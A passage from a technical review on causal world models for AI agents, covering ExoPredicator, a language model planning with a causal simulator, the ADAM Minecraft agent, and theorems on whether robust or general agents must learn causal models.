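The agent keeps learning after the demonstration. It plans with its current rules, acts, and revises the rules when a plan fails. In an example from Liang and colleagues, an early plan spilled water, and a plan from the revised model worked. The spilling rule printed in the paper is still incomplete, because water also spills when the tap runs into a full jug. The method assumes that at most one exogenous process causes any given effect, so it can learn only one of the two causes unless it invents a predicate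 that combines them. The researchers' hand-built model has such a predicate. They give the missing condition as one reason the agent does not solve every Boil task.

### Results in five tabletop environments

Liang and colleagues tested the system in five simulated environments. In the four besides Boil, the agent had to make and pour coffee, water plants from a jug of the matching colour (Grow), topple dominoes, or use fans to blow a ball through a maze. It practised in rounds of eight attempts of up to 300 steps each, and stopped improving within three rounds. The 50 test tasks in each environment had more objects or harder goals than the training tasks, such as three cups to fill instead of one.

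| Environment | Hand-built model | Learned model | No learning | Planning time, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0% | 0.9 s |
| Grow | 92.0% | 93.3% | 0% | 0.9 s |
| Boil | 100% | 92.7% | 0% | 12.2 s |
| Domino | 97.3% | 98.7% | 62.0% | 21.3 s |
| Fan | 97.3% | 97.3% | 0% | 58.2 s |

The learned model nearly matched the hand-built one, but small differences between them mean little. The percentages are consistent with 150 test tasks, which would correspond to three training runs, although the paper describes five. The text also gives a less precise figure of "over 80%" for Boil and Grow.

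The 62% scored in Domino by an agent that learned nothing is an artefact of the scoring. Some tasks contain a domino too heavy to topple, and an agent solves them by declaring the goal impossible. An agent without rules for falling dominoes declares most goals impossible, so it often gives the correct answer.

The paper compares the system with three other methods, whose scores appear only in a chart:

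- MAPLE learns by reinforcement which skill to use next, without a model of the world. It received 1,000 training tasks and 10,000 attempts per round but never reached a high success rate.
- ViLA asks Gemini 2.5 Pro for a plan directly. Without a demonstration, it did poorly everywhere. With one, it did well in Coffee, where repeating the demonstrated steps is nearly enough, but much worse in environments where the agent had to discover a rule or combine skills in a new way.
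- VisualPredicator learns symbolic rules without separate processes or varying delays. It had to treat boiling as an effect of the robot's waiting and struggled, although the researchers had given it the hand-built predicates.

When Liang and colleagues kept the hand-built rules but gave every process the same delay, success fell to almost zero. The language model's proposals were also important, because without them a single process could have up to 2⁵⁰ possible sets of conditions. Choosing among the proposals without the Bayesian score made the results worse.

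### A language model that queries a causal simulator

ExoPredicator uses a language model to write the causal model, then plans without the language model. In *Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024), a language model does the planning and uses a separately trained causal model to predict what each action would do.

The causal model builds on BISCUIT, which finds variables through on-or-off interactions. An encoder turns an image into separated latent variables, and a transition model predicts their next values from an action described in words, such as "you toggled the cyan traffic light". A small network, trained on a few labelled images, maps the latent variables to named quantities, and fixed rules turn these into sentences about the scene.

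During planning, LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters proposes actions, the causal model predicts the result of each, and LLaMA 3 rates how promising each action is. A tree search repeats this cycle over many possible action sequences. In the baseline, LLaMA 3 also predicts the results, using a prompt that describes the environment's dynamics and gives two examples of the action in question.

The researchers tested both versions in a grid world where cars move by themselves when their traffic light is green, and in iTHOR's simulated kitchen. In the table, a prediction is correct if the model gets the state right after the given number of steps, and a plan succeeds if it reaches the goal in the real simulator.

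| Environment | Steps | Correct predictions, causal model | Correct predictions, language model | Successful plans, causal model | Successful plans, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 82.4% | 48.2% | – | – |
| Kitchen | 2 | 68.0% | 28.5% | 58% | 25% |
| Kitchen | 4 | 63.0% | 11.0% | 44% | 11% |
| Grid | 1 | 95.4% | 39.1% | – | – |
| Grid | 2 | 92.2% | 22.0% | 95% | 20% |
| Grid | 4 | 82.9% | 8.5% | 73% | 11% |
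| Grid | 6 | 79.7% | 4.5% | 46% | 8% |
| Grid | 8 | 75.8% | 0.5% | 42% | 6% |

The causal model leads by a wide margin at every horizon. In the grid world, planning success falls from 95% to 42%, faster than prediction accuracy does, so many of the failures on long tasks probably come from the language model's proposals and judgements.

In the kitchen, the causal model makes most of its errors when handling objects. It correctly predicted the result of switching something on or off in 95.7% of cases, but the result of picking something up in only 43.1%, compared with 69.2% for the language model alone. Gkountouras and colleagues attribute this to the causal model treating an object's three coordinates as independent and its interactions as either on or off.

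The baseline does not isolate the effect of causal understanding, contrary to the study's claim. In the grid world, the causal model learned from a million images of the environment, while the baseline had a written description and two examples. The study did not include a dense dynamics model trained on the same images, which would have shown whether the separated variables helped. The results do show that a language model plans better with a trained simulator than with its own guesses.

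### Learning Minecraft's recipes by removing items

In the game Minecraft, players gather materials and craft tools in a long chain. Logs give planks, planks and sticks make a wooden pickaxe, the pickaxe mines stone, and several steps later an iron pickaxe mines diamonds. *ADAM* (Yu and Lu, 2024) presents an agent that learns this chain as a causal graph. The nodes are items and actions, and an arrow from one item to another means the player needs the first to get the second.

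The agent has 41 ready-made actions, but their names are hidden behind letters, so it has to find out what each one does. For each action, it proceeds as follows:

1. Start the game with every item seen so far in the inventory, carry out the action several times, and record what disappears and what appears.
2. Ask a language model which items were needed and which were produced.
3. Start again with only the items it named, to check that they are enough.
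4. Remove one of these items at a time and repeat the action. If the product never appears, keep the arrow from the removed item. If it appears even once, delete the arrow.

For example, the language model might list logs and a crafting table as requirements for planks. The agent can still make planks without the table but never without logs, so only the arrow from logs to planks is kept. Removing an item is an intervention on the inventory, which the agent can set freely only because the game lets it start with any items.

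The test can go wrong by chance. If an ore turns up in half of all attempts, five attempts in a row will fail about 3% of the time, and the agent would then keep a false arrow from an irrelevant item. The test can also go wrong when the language model lists two tools that can each do the job. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the test may delete both arrows.

ADAM's learned graph was on average 2 arrows away from the correct one, compared with 32 for an empty graph. One competitor, a causal-discovery method, was 10 arrows away, which fits Yu and Lu's statement that competing methods had at least 30% errors or omissions. But three language-model agents that split up the problem as ADAM does, without being able to intervene, were only 4 or 5 arrows away, or about 12 to 16%. Much of ADAM's accuracy therefore comes from studying one action at a time and knowing that causes precede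 effects. Without those two methods, it was 19 arrows away.

### Altered recipes as a control

A language model trained on Minecraft guides can reproduce most of these recipes, so a correct graph does not necessarily show that the agent discovered anything. To test this, Yu and Lu changed the recipes and compared ADAM with Voyager, an earlier agent in which a language model writes programs to play the game. The table gives the average number of steps in successful runs and the number of successes in three attempts.

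| Agent | Wooden tool, normal game | Wooden tool, altered game | Diamond, normal game | Diamond, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAM | 23 (3/3) | 28 (3/3) | 68 (3/3) | 109 (2/3) |
| ADAM, parallel trials | 12 (3/3) | 15 (3/3) | 34 (3/3) | 61 (2/3) |
| Voyager, told the goals | 7 (3/3) | 108 (2/3) | 75 (2/3) | none (0/3) |

In the normal game, Voyager made its first tools much faster than ADAM, as expected, since it already knew the recipes. ADAM's reported 2.2-fold advantage over Voyager in reaching diamonds is for its parallel version. Without parallel trials, ADAM took 68 steps and Voyager took 75, a difference well within the noise.

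In the altered game, Voyager's performance collapsed, while ADAM was about 60% slower at obtaining diamonds. But the comparison overstates the benefit of the graph. When Voyager tries to craft something without the right materials, it receives a message listing what it needs. Yu and Lu kept these messages even where they no longer matched the new recipes, so Voyager had false instructions as well as outdated knowledge.

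A second, cleaner test in the same paper measures how often ADAM's procedure finds the right causes with different language models. GPT-4 succeeded in 35 of 35 cases in both versions of the game. The weaker Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded in 23 cases in the normal game and 16 in the altered one. Training Llama 2 on questions about Minecraft recipes raised its score to 27 in the normal game, but it scored 15 in the altered one. Some of Llama 2's apparent causal discovery was therefore recall, which the normal game alone could not have shown.

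ExoPredicator includes a partial control for prior knowledge. In its Grow environment, a plant grows only when the jug and pot have the same colour, which a robot could not know from general knowledge, as it could know that a burner heats water. The agent learned this rule, and the language-model planner failed to. The domino environment is a weaker control. Its rule is that red dominoes are too heavy to topple, but the prompt that the system uses after a failure suggests that colours may stand for hidden properties such as being too heavy. Liang and colleagues did not change the rules of the familiar environments. Gkountouras and colleagues did not change any rules either, although the baseline's poor predictions in the grid world suggest that prior knowledge was of little use there.

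### What designers supply

Each of these systems starts with much of the problem already solved. ExoPredicator receives the goal predicate, the basic predicates and the robot's skills. Its invented predicates read object features, such as a jug's fullness, directly from the simulator. With a camera, the system would first have to estimate the fullness from images. ADAM reads its variables from the inventory, where the game lists them by name. Gkountouras and colleagues' system comes closest to finding its own variables, but it still needs labelled images to name them.

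The graphs also leave continuous control to the skills. A plan that includes picking up a jug assumes that the gripper will hold it. If each of the eight skills in the boiling plan worked 95% of the time on a real robot, all eight would work in 0.95⁸, or 66%, of attempts, unless the robot noticed failures and retried. The 95% figure is generous, since RoboJEPA's largest model grasped objects in 67% of real trials.

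A skill can also give the agent information that it should have had to find. Yu and Lu say that ADAM plays without information hidden from human players, because its language model receives only screenshots and the inventory. But Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EviCraft* that the mining tools used by ADAM and Voyager search the loaded game world for the nearest ore, including buried ore that the player has never seen.

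Yi and colleagues built a version of the game in which tools can use only what the agent has seen or touched. They did not test ADAM. Three mid-sized language-model agents reached a diamond in 32 to 40% of runs under this restriction, compared with 76 to 94% with the usual tools. For two of the models, giving the hidden information back to the tools but not to the language model recovered 70 to 98% of the difference in score. A graph of recipes does not help with this part of the task, because it shows that mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe but not where the diamond is.

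### Minecraft without a causal graph

Later agents that build no causal graph have gone much further in Minecraft than ADAM. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four general-purpose coding agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes. The model calls cost about $520 at list prices.

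The agents had no separate world model, but their shared notes included causal rules. About 21 hours in, one agent worked out that the dragon kept recovering because ten crystals were healing it, and that the team could reach the crystals by stacking dirt. The team destroyed all ten over the next few hours, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal was destroyed. An event graph could represent the healing rule with an arrow from each crystal to the dragon's health.

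The game had its normal rules, so this run cannot show how much the agents learned and how much they already knew. The agents also controlled their players through Mineflayer, the programming library behind the tools of ADAM and Voyager, so they demonstrated planning and coordination more than searching for hidden things.

Learning from pixels, without ready-made actions, is much harder. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4, which uses a learned dynamics model, made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 test episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. Comparing these results with ADAM's two or three successes in three attempts does not show which kind of model is better, because one of ADAM's actions replaces hundreds of Dreamer 4's mouse movements and key presses.

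## Whether capable agents learn a causal model anyway

In the systems described so far, designers either drew the causal graph or built a network to look for one. Several theorems published since 2024 suggest that this effort may matter less than it seems, because an agent that can handle enough different situations must contain the information in a model of its environment, whatever its architecture. If that holds for robots, a sufficiently capable learned dynamics model would contain causal knowledge that its designers did not build in.

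Researchers often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 for the claim that a good controller must model the system it controls. However, a controller that takes the same action in every state can satisfy the theorem. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result that rules out such trivial cases.

### Reading a graph off an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt describe a task as a causal graph with two extra nodes, the agent's decision and a utility, which is the number the agent tries to maximise. The agent may observe some of the other variables before it decides. A distribution shift is an intervention on those other variables. The theorem uses local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing the value, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. It also uses mixtures, which pick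 one of several local interventions at random with known probabilities. Anyone can describe these shifts without knowing the graph.

The agent learns which shift has occurred and must act well at once, without retraining. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best that any policy could achieve after the shift. The theorem requires the regret to stay below a bound δ for every mixture of local interventions.

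Suppose a robot must choose rubber or plastic feet before crossing a floor it cannot see. It scores 1 for rubber on a wet floor or plastic on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. When a water valve is closed, the floor is dry with probability 0.8. An experimenter knows the scoring rule but not this probability, and can only watch what the robot chooses.

The experimenter announces that someone will close the valve with probability q and otherwise pour water on the floor. The expected scores are:

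plastic: 0.8q

rubber: 0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q

Rubber and plastic are equally good choices at q = 0.625. A robot that always makes the best choice fits rubber below this value and plastic above it. The experimenter varies q, sees the choice change at 0.625, and calculates 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

The experimenter then repeats the test with the valve open, mixing opening the valve with drying the floor by hand. If the floor is wet with probability 0.9 when the valve is open, the choice flips at q = 0.556. Setting the valve changes the chance of a wet floor from 0.2 to 0.9, so the valve is a cause of the wet floor. If the two were linked only because a caretaker opened the valve and mopped the floor on the same days, setting the valve would not affect the floor, and both tests would give the same probability. To check that an arrow is direct, the experimenter repeats the tests while holding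 all the other variables fixed.

Richens and Everitt prove that an optimal agent's choices under all mixtures of interventions determine the causal graph and probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The result holds for almost all tasks that meet the assumptions. The exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but never the average utility.

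The experimenter learns less from an imperfect agent. If the robot's expected score can fall up to 0.05 below the best possible, the robot may flip its decision anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the experimenter can conclude only that the probability lies between 0.76 and 0.84. When the regret δ is small, the error grows in proportion to δ, and the experimenter can miss arrows whose effect is smaller than the error.

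### When the action changes the world

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not influence any other variable that affects the utility, just as the robot's choice of feet does not make the floor wet or dry. Classifying an image usually meets this condition, because the label does not change the scene. Pushing a block to a target does not, because the push moves the block and the utility depends on where the block ends up. They acknowledge that the assumption excludes most control and reinforcement learning tasks. The theorem as proved in 2024 therefore covers almost none of the planning tasks in the earlier sections.

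Treating a long task as a single choice of policy does not avoid the problem, because the policy still changes the states that determine the reward. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to such tasks, since the assumption that decisions do not affect these states mainly simplifies the proofs.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves an extension, using the example of a robot in an industrial plant that moves around, handles tools and transforms products. An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, lists what the experimenter must know beforehand, including all the variables, the utility function, and the direct effects of the action with their probabilities. In the blocks example, the experimenter would need to know how the hand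 moves the first block before the method could recover the arrow from the first block to the second. The workshop version also requires an agent that makes the best choice under every shift, with zero regret.

For tasks that unfold over time, the workshop version requires the experimenter to know less. It considers two consecutive steps and treats the earlier action as an ordinary variable, so the experimenter needs to know only the later action's effects within its own step, and the method recovers the effects of the earlier action. But the agent's utility in this construction is the reward at the later step alone, so the proof relies on an agent that reacts perfectly to shifts and doesn't require it to plan far ahead.

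An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that the agent in the 2024 theorem receives the shift directly as an input, whereas a real agent has to detect it through sensors that are part of the same world. Richens and Everitt answer that knowing the shift makes the task easier, so an agent that has to detect the shift itself needs at least the same knowledge. The objection does show that the regret bound is a strong premise, because a robot whose sensors cannot detect a shift will seldom meet it.

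*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) uses an explicit causal graph to handle unannounced shifts in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are decision problems where the agent does not see the full state. The planner represents each possible shift as an intervention on the causal model and keeps a joint probability distribution over the current state and the shift that may have occurred. Standard POMDP planning methods still apply because the value of the best plan over a fixed horizon keeps the mathematical form they rely on.

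### Agents that can reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent fully observes, and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is a set of states or actions to reach now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can follow one another in a sequence, whose length is called the depth, and the agent may have a choice of sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. For any goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability.

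The proof estimates probabilities from how the agent bets on its own results. Suppose that nudging a cup tips it over with probability 0.7, and the goal requires ten nudges, with the cup set upright in between. Moving left first commits the robot to tipping the cup at most k times, and moving right first commits it to more than k. The chance of at most six tips is 35%, and of at most seven 62%, so a robot that picks the likelier outcome goes right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. An observer who sees this switch can conclude that the probability of tipping the cup is between about 0.65 and 0.74.

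For the recovered probability P̂ and the true one P, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this bound for a transition with P = 0.5.

| Depth n | Agent with 90% of the best success rate | Agent with 10% of the best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 (no information) |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long goals must still have learned the transitions accurately. The bound on its error is weaker for rare events. For a transition with probability P = 0.01, a goal depth of 101 and 90% of the best success rate, the error can reach 0.015, which is larger than P. A fairly competent robot can therefore know almost nothing about a contact that seldom happens.

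Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, their agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing in this case. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank with depth at the rate the theorem predicts.

#### Short-sighted agents

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent has to reach every goal immediately after its first action, no procedure can put any bound on the transition probabilities by watching it, even if it makes the best choice for every goal. In the slippery-floor example, a robot that always pushes hard would still be right if the true success rates were 0.2 for hard pushes and 0.1 for gentle ones, because it only has to know which push is better.

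The robot with the rubber feet also made a single decision, but its decision revealed a probability because the experimenter announced q. The robot therefore had to compare an unknown probability with a known one. In the cup example, k has the same role.

#### What transition probabilities leave out

An agent that can reach any goal may still not know which of two variables causes the other. Suppose that when a robot pulls a lever, there is a 0.8 probability that a hatch is open and a lamp is lit in the next frame. Otherwise, the hatch is shut and the lamp is dark. The hatch may switch on the lamp as it opens, or the lamp's circuit may release the hatch. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, and the robot should pull the lever whether it wants an open hatch or a lit lamp. But if a technician disables the lamp, the hatch still opens with probability 0.8 in the first case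 and never opens in the second.

Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. The extra knowledge concerns variables that affect each other within one time step. If every effect takes at least one step and CDL's other assumptions hold, the transition probabilities determine the graph, because CDL's tests use only those probabilities. So the causal knowledge that a robot's skills imply depends partly on whether its camera is fast enough to see the hatch move before the lamp lights.

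The "world model" in this theorem is a table of transition probabilities, which a dense model can represent as well as a graph-structured one. Richens and colleagues take their result as a reason to build agents with an explicit dynamics model, since they argue a general agent must learn one anyway, but the result is not a reason to prefer a model whose graph has few arrows.

### The selection theorems of 2026

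Selection theorems derive an agent's properties from its performance. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result of Richens and colleagues to agents that randomize their choices, provided their success rate is more than half the best possible. It also covers environments that the agent sees only in part, and shows that goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough for the result.

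Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (March 2026) assumes that an agent performs well on average, instead of on every goal. It treats every test as a bet on whether an event will happen. For an event with probability 0.9, an agent that bets on the less likely outcome with probability w loses a fraction 0.89w of the best possible success rate, so a 5% loss means it bets wrongly about 6% of the time. For an event with probability 0.55, the fraction is only 0.18w, so the same loss allows wrong bets 27% of the time. Low average regret therefore requires an agent to get clear cases mostly right, but barely constrains its bets on events with probability near 0.5.

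Bets at even odds show only whether an event is more or less likely than not. Nayebi recovers the probability itself by offering the same bet against lotteries with different known chances of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced, and an agent that always picks the better option, the average squared error is at most 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.05.

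Nayebi proves that an agent needs memory when it does not see the full state. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that treats them alike must lose on at least one. A robot looking at a closed drawer, for example, has to remember whether someone put a cup inside.

If choosing an action amounts to intervening, the recovered probabilities describe the effects of interventions, but they do not generally determine counterfactuals. An agent that handles every goal perfectly would act the same way in both of the earlier lamp worlds, because those worlds differ only in their counterfactuals.

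### Recovering a model, storing it and learning it cheaply

These theorems prove that an outsider can recover information about the environment from a capable agent's behaviour. They do not prove that the agent stores this information as a graph, or that supplying a graph reduces the resources needed to train the agent.

Richens and colleagues say their result shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* makes the same point about the 2024 theorem and calls the term "world model" in the paper's title misleading. It compares the theorem to one in economics, which shows that a person whose bets obey certain rules acts as if maximising a utility function, but people don't conclude from this that the person's brain contains the function.

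The robot with the rubber feet could work from a printed list that gives an action for every shift. One entry would be to fit plastic feet when someone closes the valve with probability above 0.625 and wets the floor the rest of the time. An experimenter could compute the 0.8 from this list, but the list contains neither that number nor any causal arrows.

Such a list soon becomes too long for a network of limited size to store. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to leave alone, switch on or switch off each of 20 yes-or-no variables. A graph with three parents per variable needs only 20 × 2³ = 160 probabilities to cover all of these combinations. The network would therefore have to reuse knowledge across shifts. This makes it plausible that it learns separate mechanisms, but limited storage only implies a compact representation, which could take some other form.

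Finding out what a network stores requires looking inside it. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike those in training. This is good evidence that the network stored the state of the board and used it, but a stored state is not a causal graph.

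Richens and Everitt prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out good policies for every shift and for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. The theorem does not establish how many examples are needed to learn that model, or how that number compares with what a dense network would need. The evidence that a graph saves data comes from simulations such as Madapathi's, where the graph-structured model predicted better with a fifth of the data.

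### Building causality in or relying on scale

Gupta and colleagues argue that designers should build causal considerations into large models for robots, mainly because of the data available. Internet video is plentiful but doesn't record actions, while recordings with actions are scarce and expensive, so a large model will learn mostly by watching. They also list obstacles to the traditional approach. Its assumptions are often impossible to check, and it suits a general model badly because researchers have to work out which effects the data can identify for each new problem.

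They suggest penalties that favour sparse latent states, representations that keep only what the agent can control, and exploration that seeks out the most informative interventions, none of which requires a hand-drawn graph. They expect the accuracy of a recovered graph to matter less for such models than for traditional causal methods. They would instead evaluate a model by training it on biased data and testing whether it predicts the results of actions chosen without that bias.

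Gupta and colleagues cite Richens and Everitt's theorem in support, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. If every robust agent ends up with causal knowledge, a developer can train for robustness and the agent will acquire that knowledge in the process. Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, and that this might explain how broad abilities emerge from narrow training objectives. The idea that an agent can learn a world model that nobody designed is now familiar enough that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) devotes a section to language models as implicit world models.

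Those who expect scale and interaction data to be enough can therefore accept much of the causal argument. A robot that chooses its own actions removes most confounding from its data, and training in varied surroundings penalises a network that predicts a door's state from the clock. With enough interaction data from varied surroundings, a large network should learn the effects of actions, whatever form its representation takes. RoboJEPA improves steadily with size, which is consistent with this view but does not show that the larger models learned causes.

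The reply is weakest when the training data fit several causal models equally well. Richens and Everitt stress that an incentive to learn a causal model does not help in that case. They give the example of a classifier trained on one set of features and labels. The data fit both a world in which the label causes the features and one in which the features cause the label, and without further assumptions no classifier can be robust to shifts in both. The slippery-floor log has the same problem, which a larger network cannot solve. Random pushes would solve it, but a robot cannot randomise everything that matters, such as the behaviour of the people around it.

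Most robots also need far less than robustness to every shift. A kitchen robot should cope with a wet floor or a moved kettle, but not with a world where burners cool water. In Nayebi's results, what an agent must know depends on the tasks used to test it, so this robot could do its work with a network that has learned some of the causal relations in its kitchen and gets the rest wrong.
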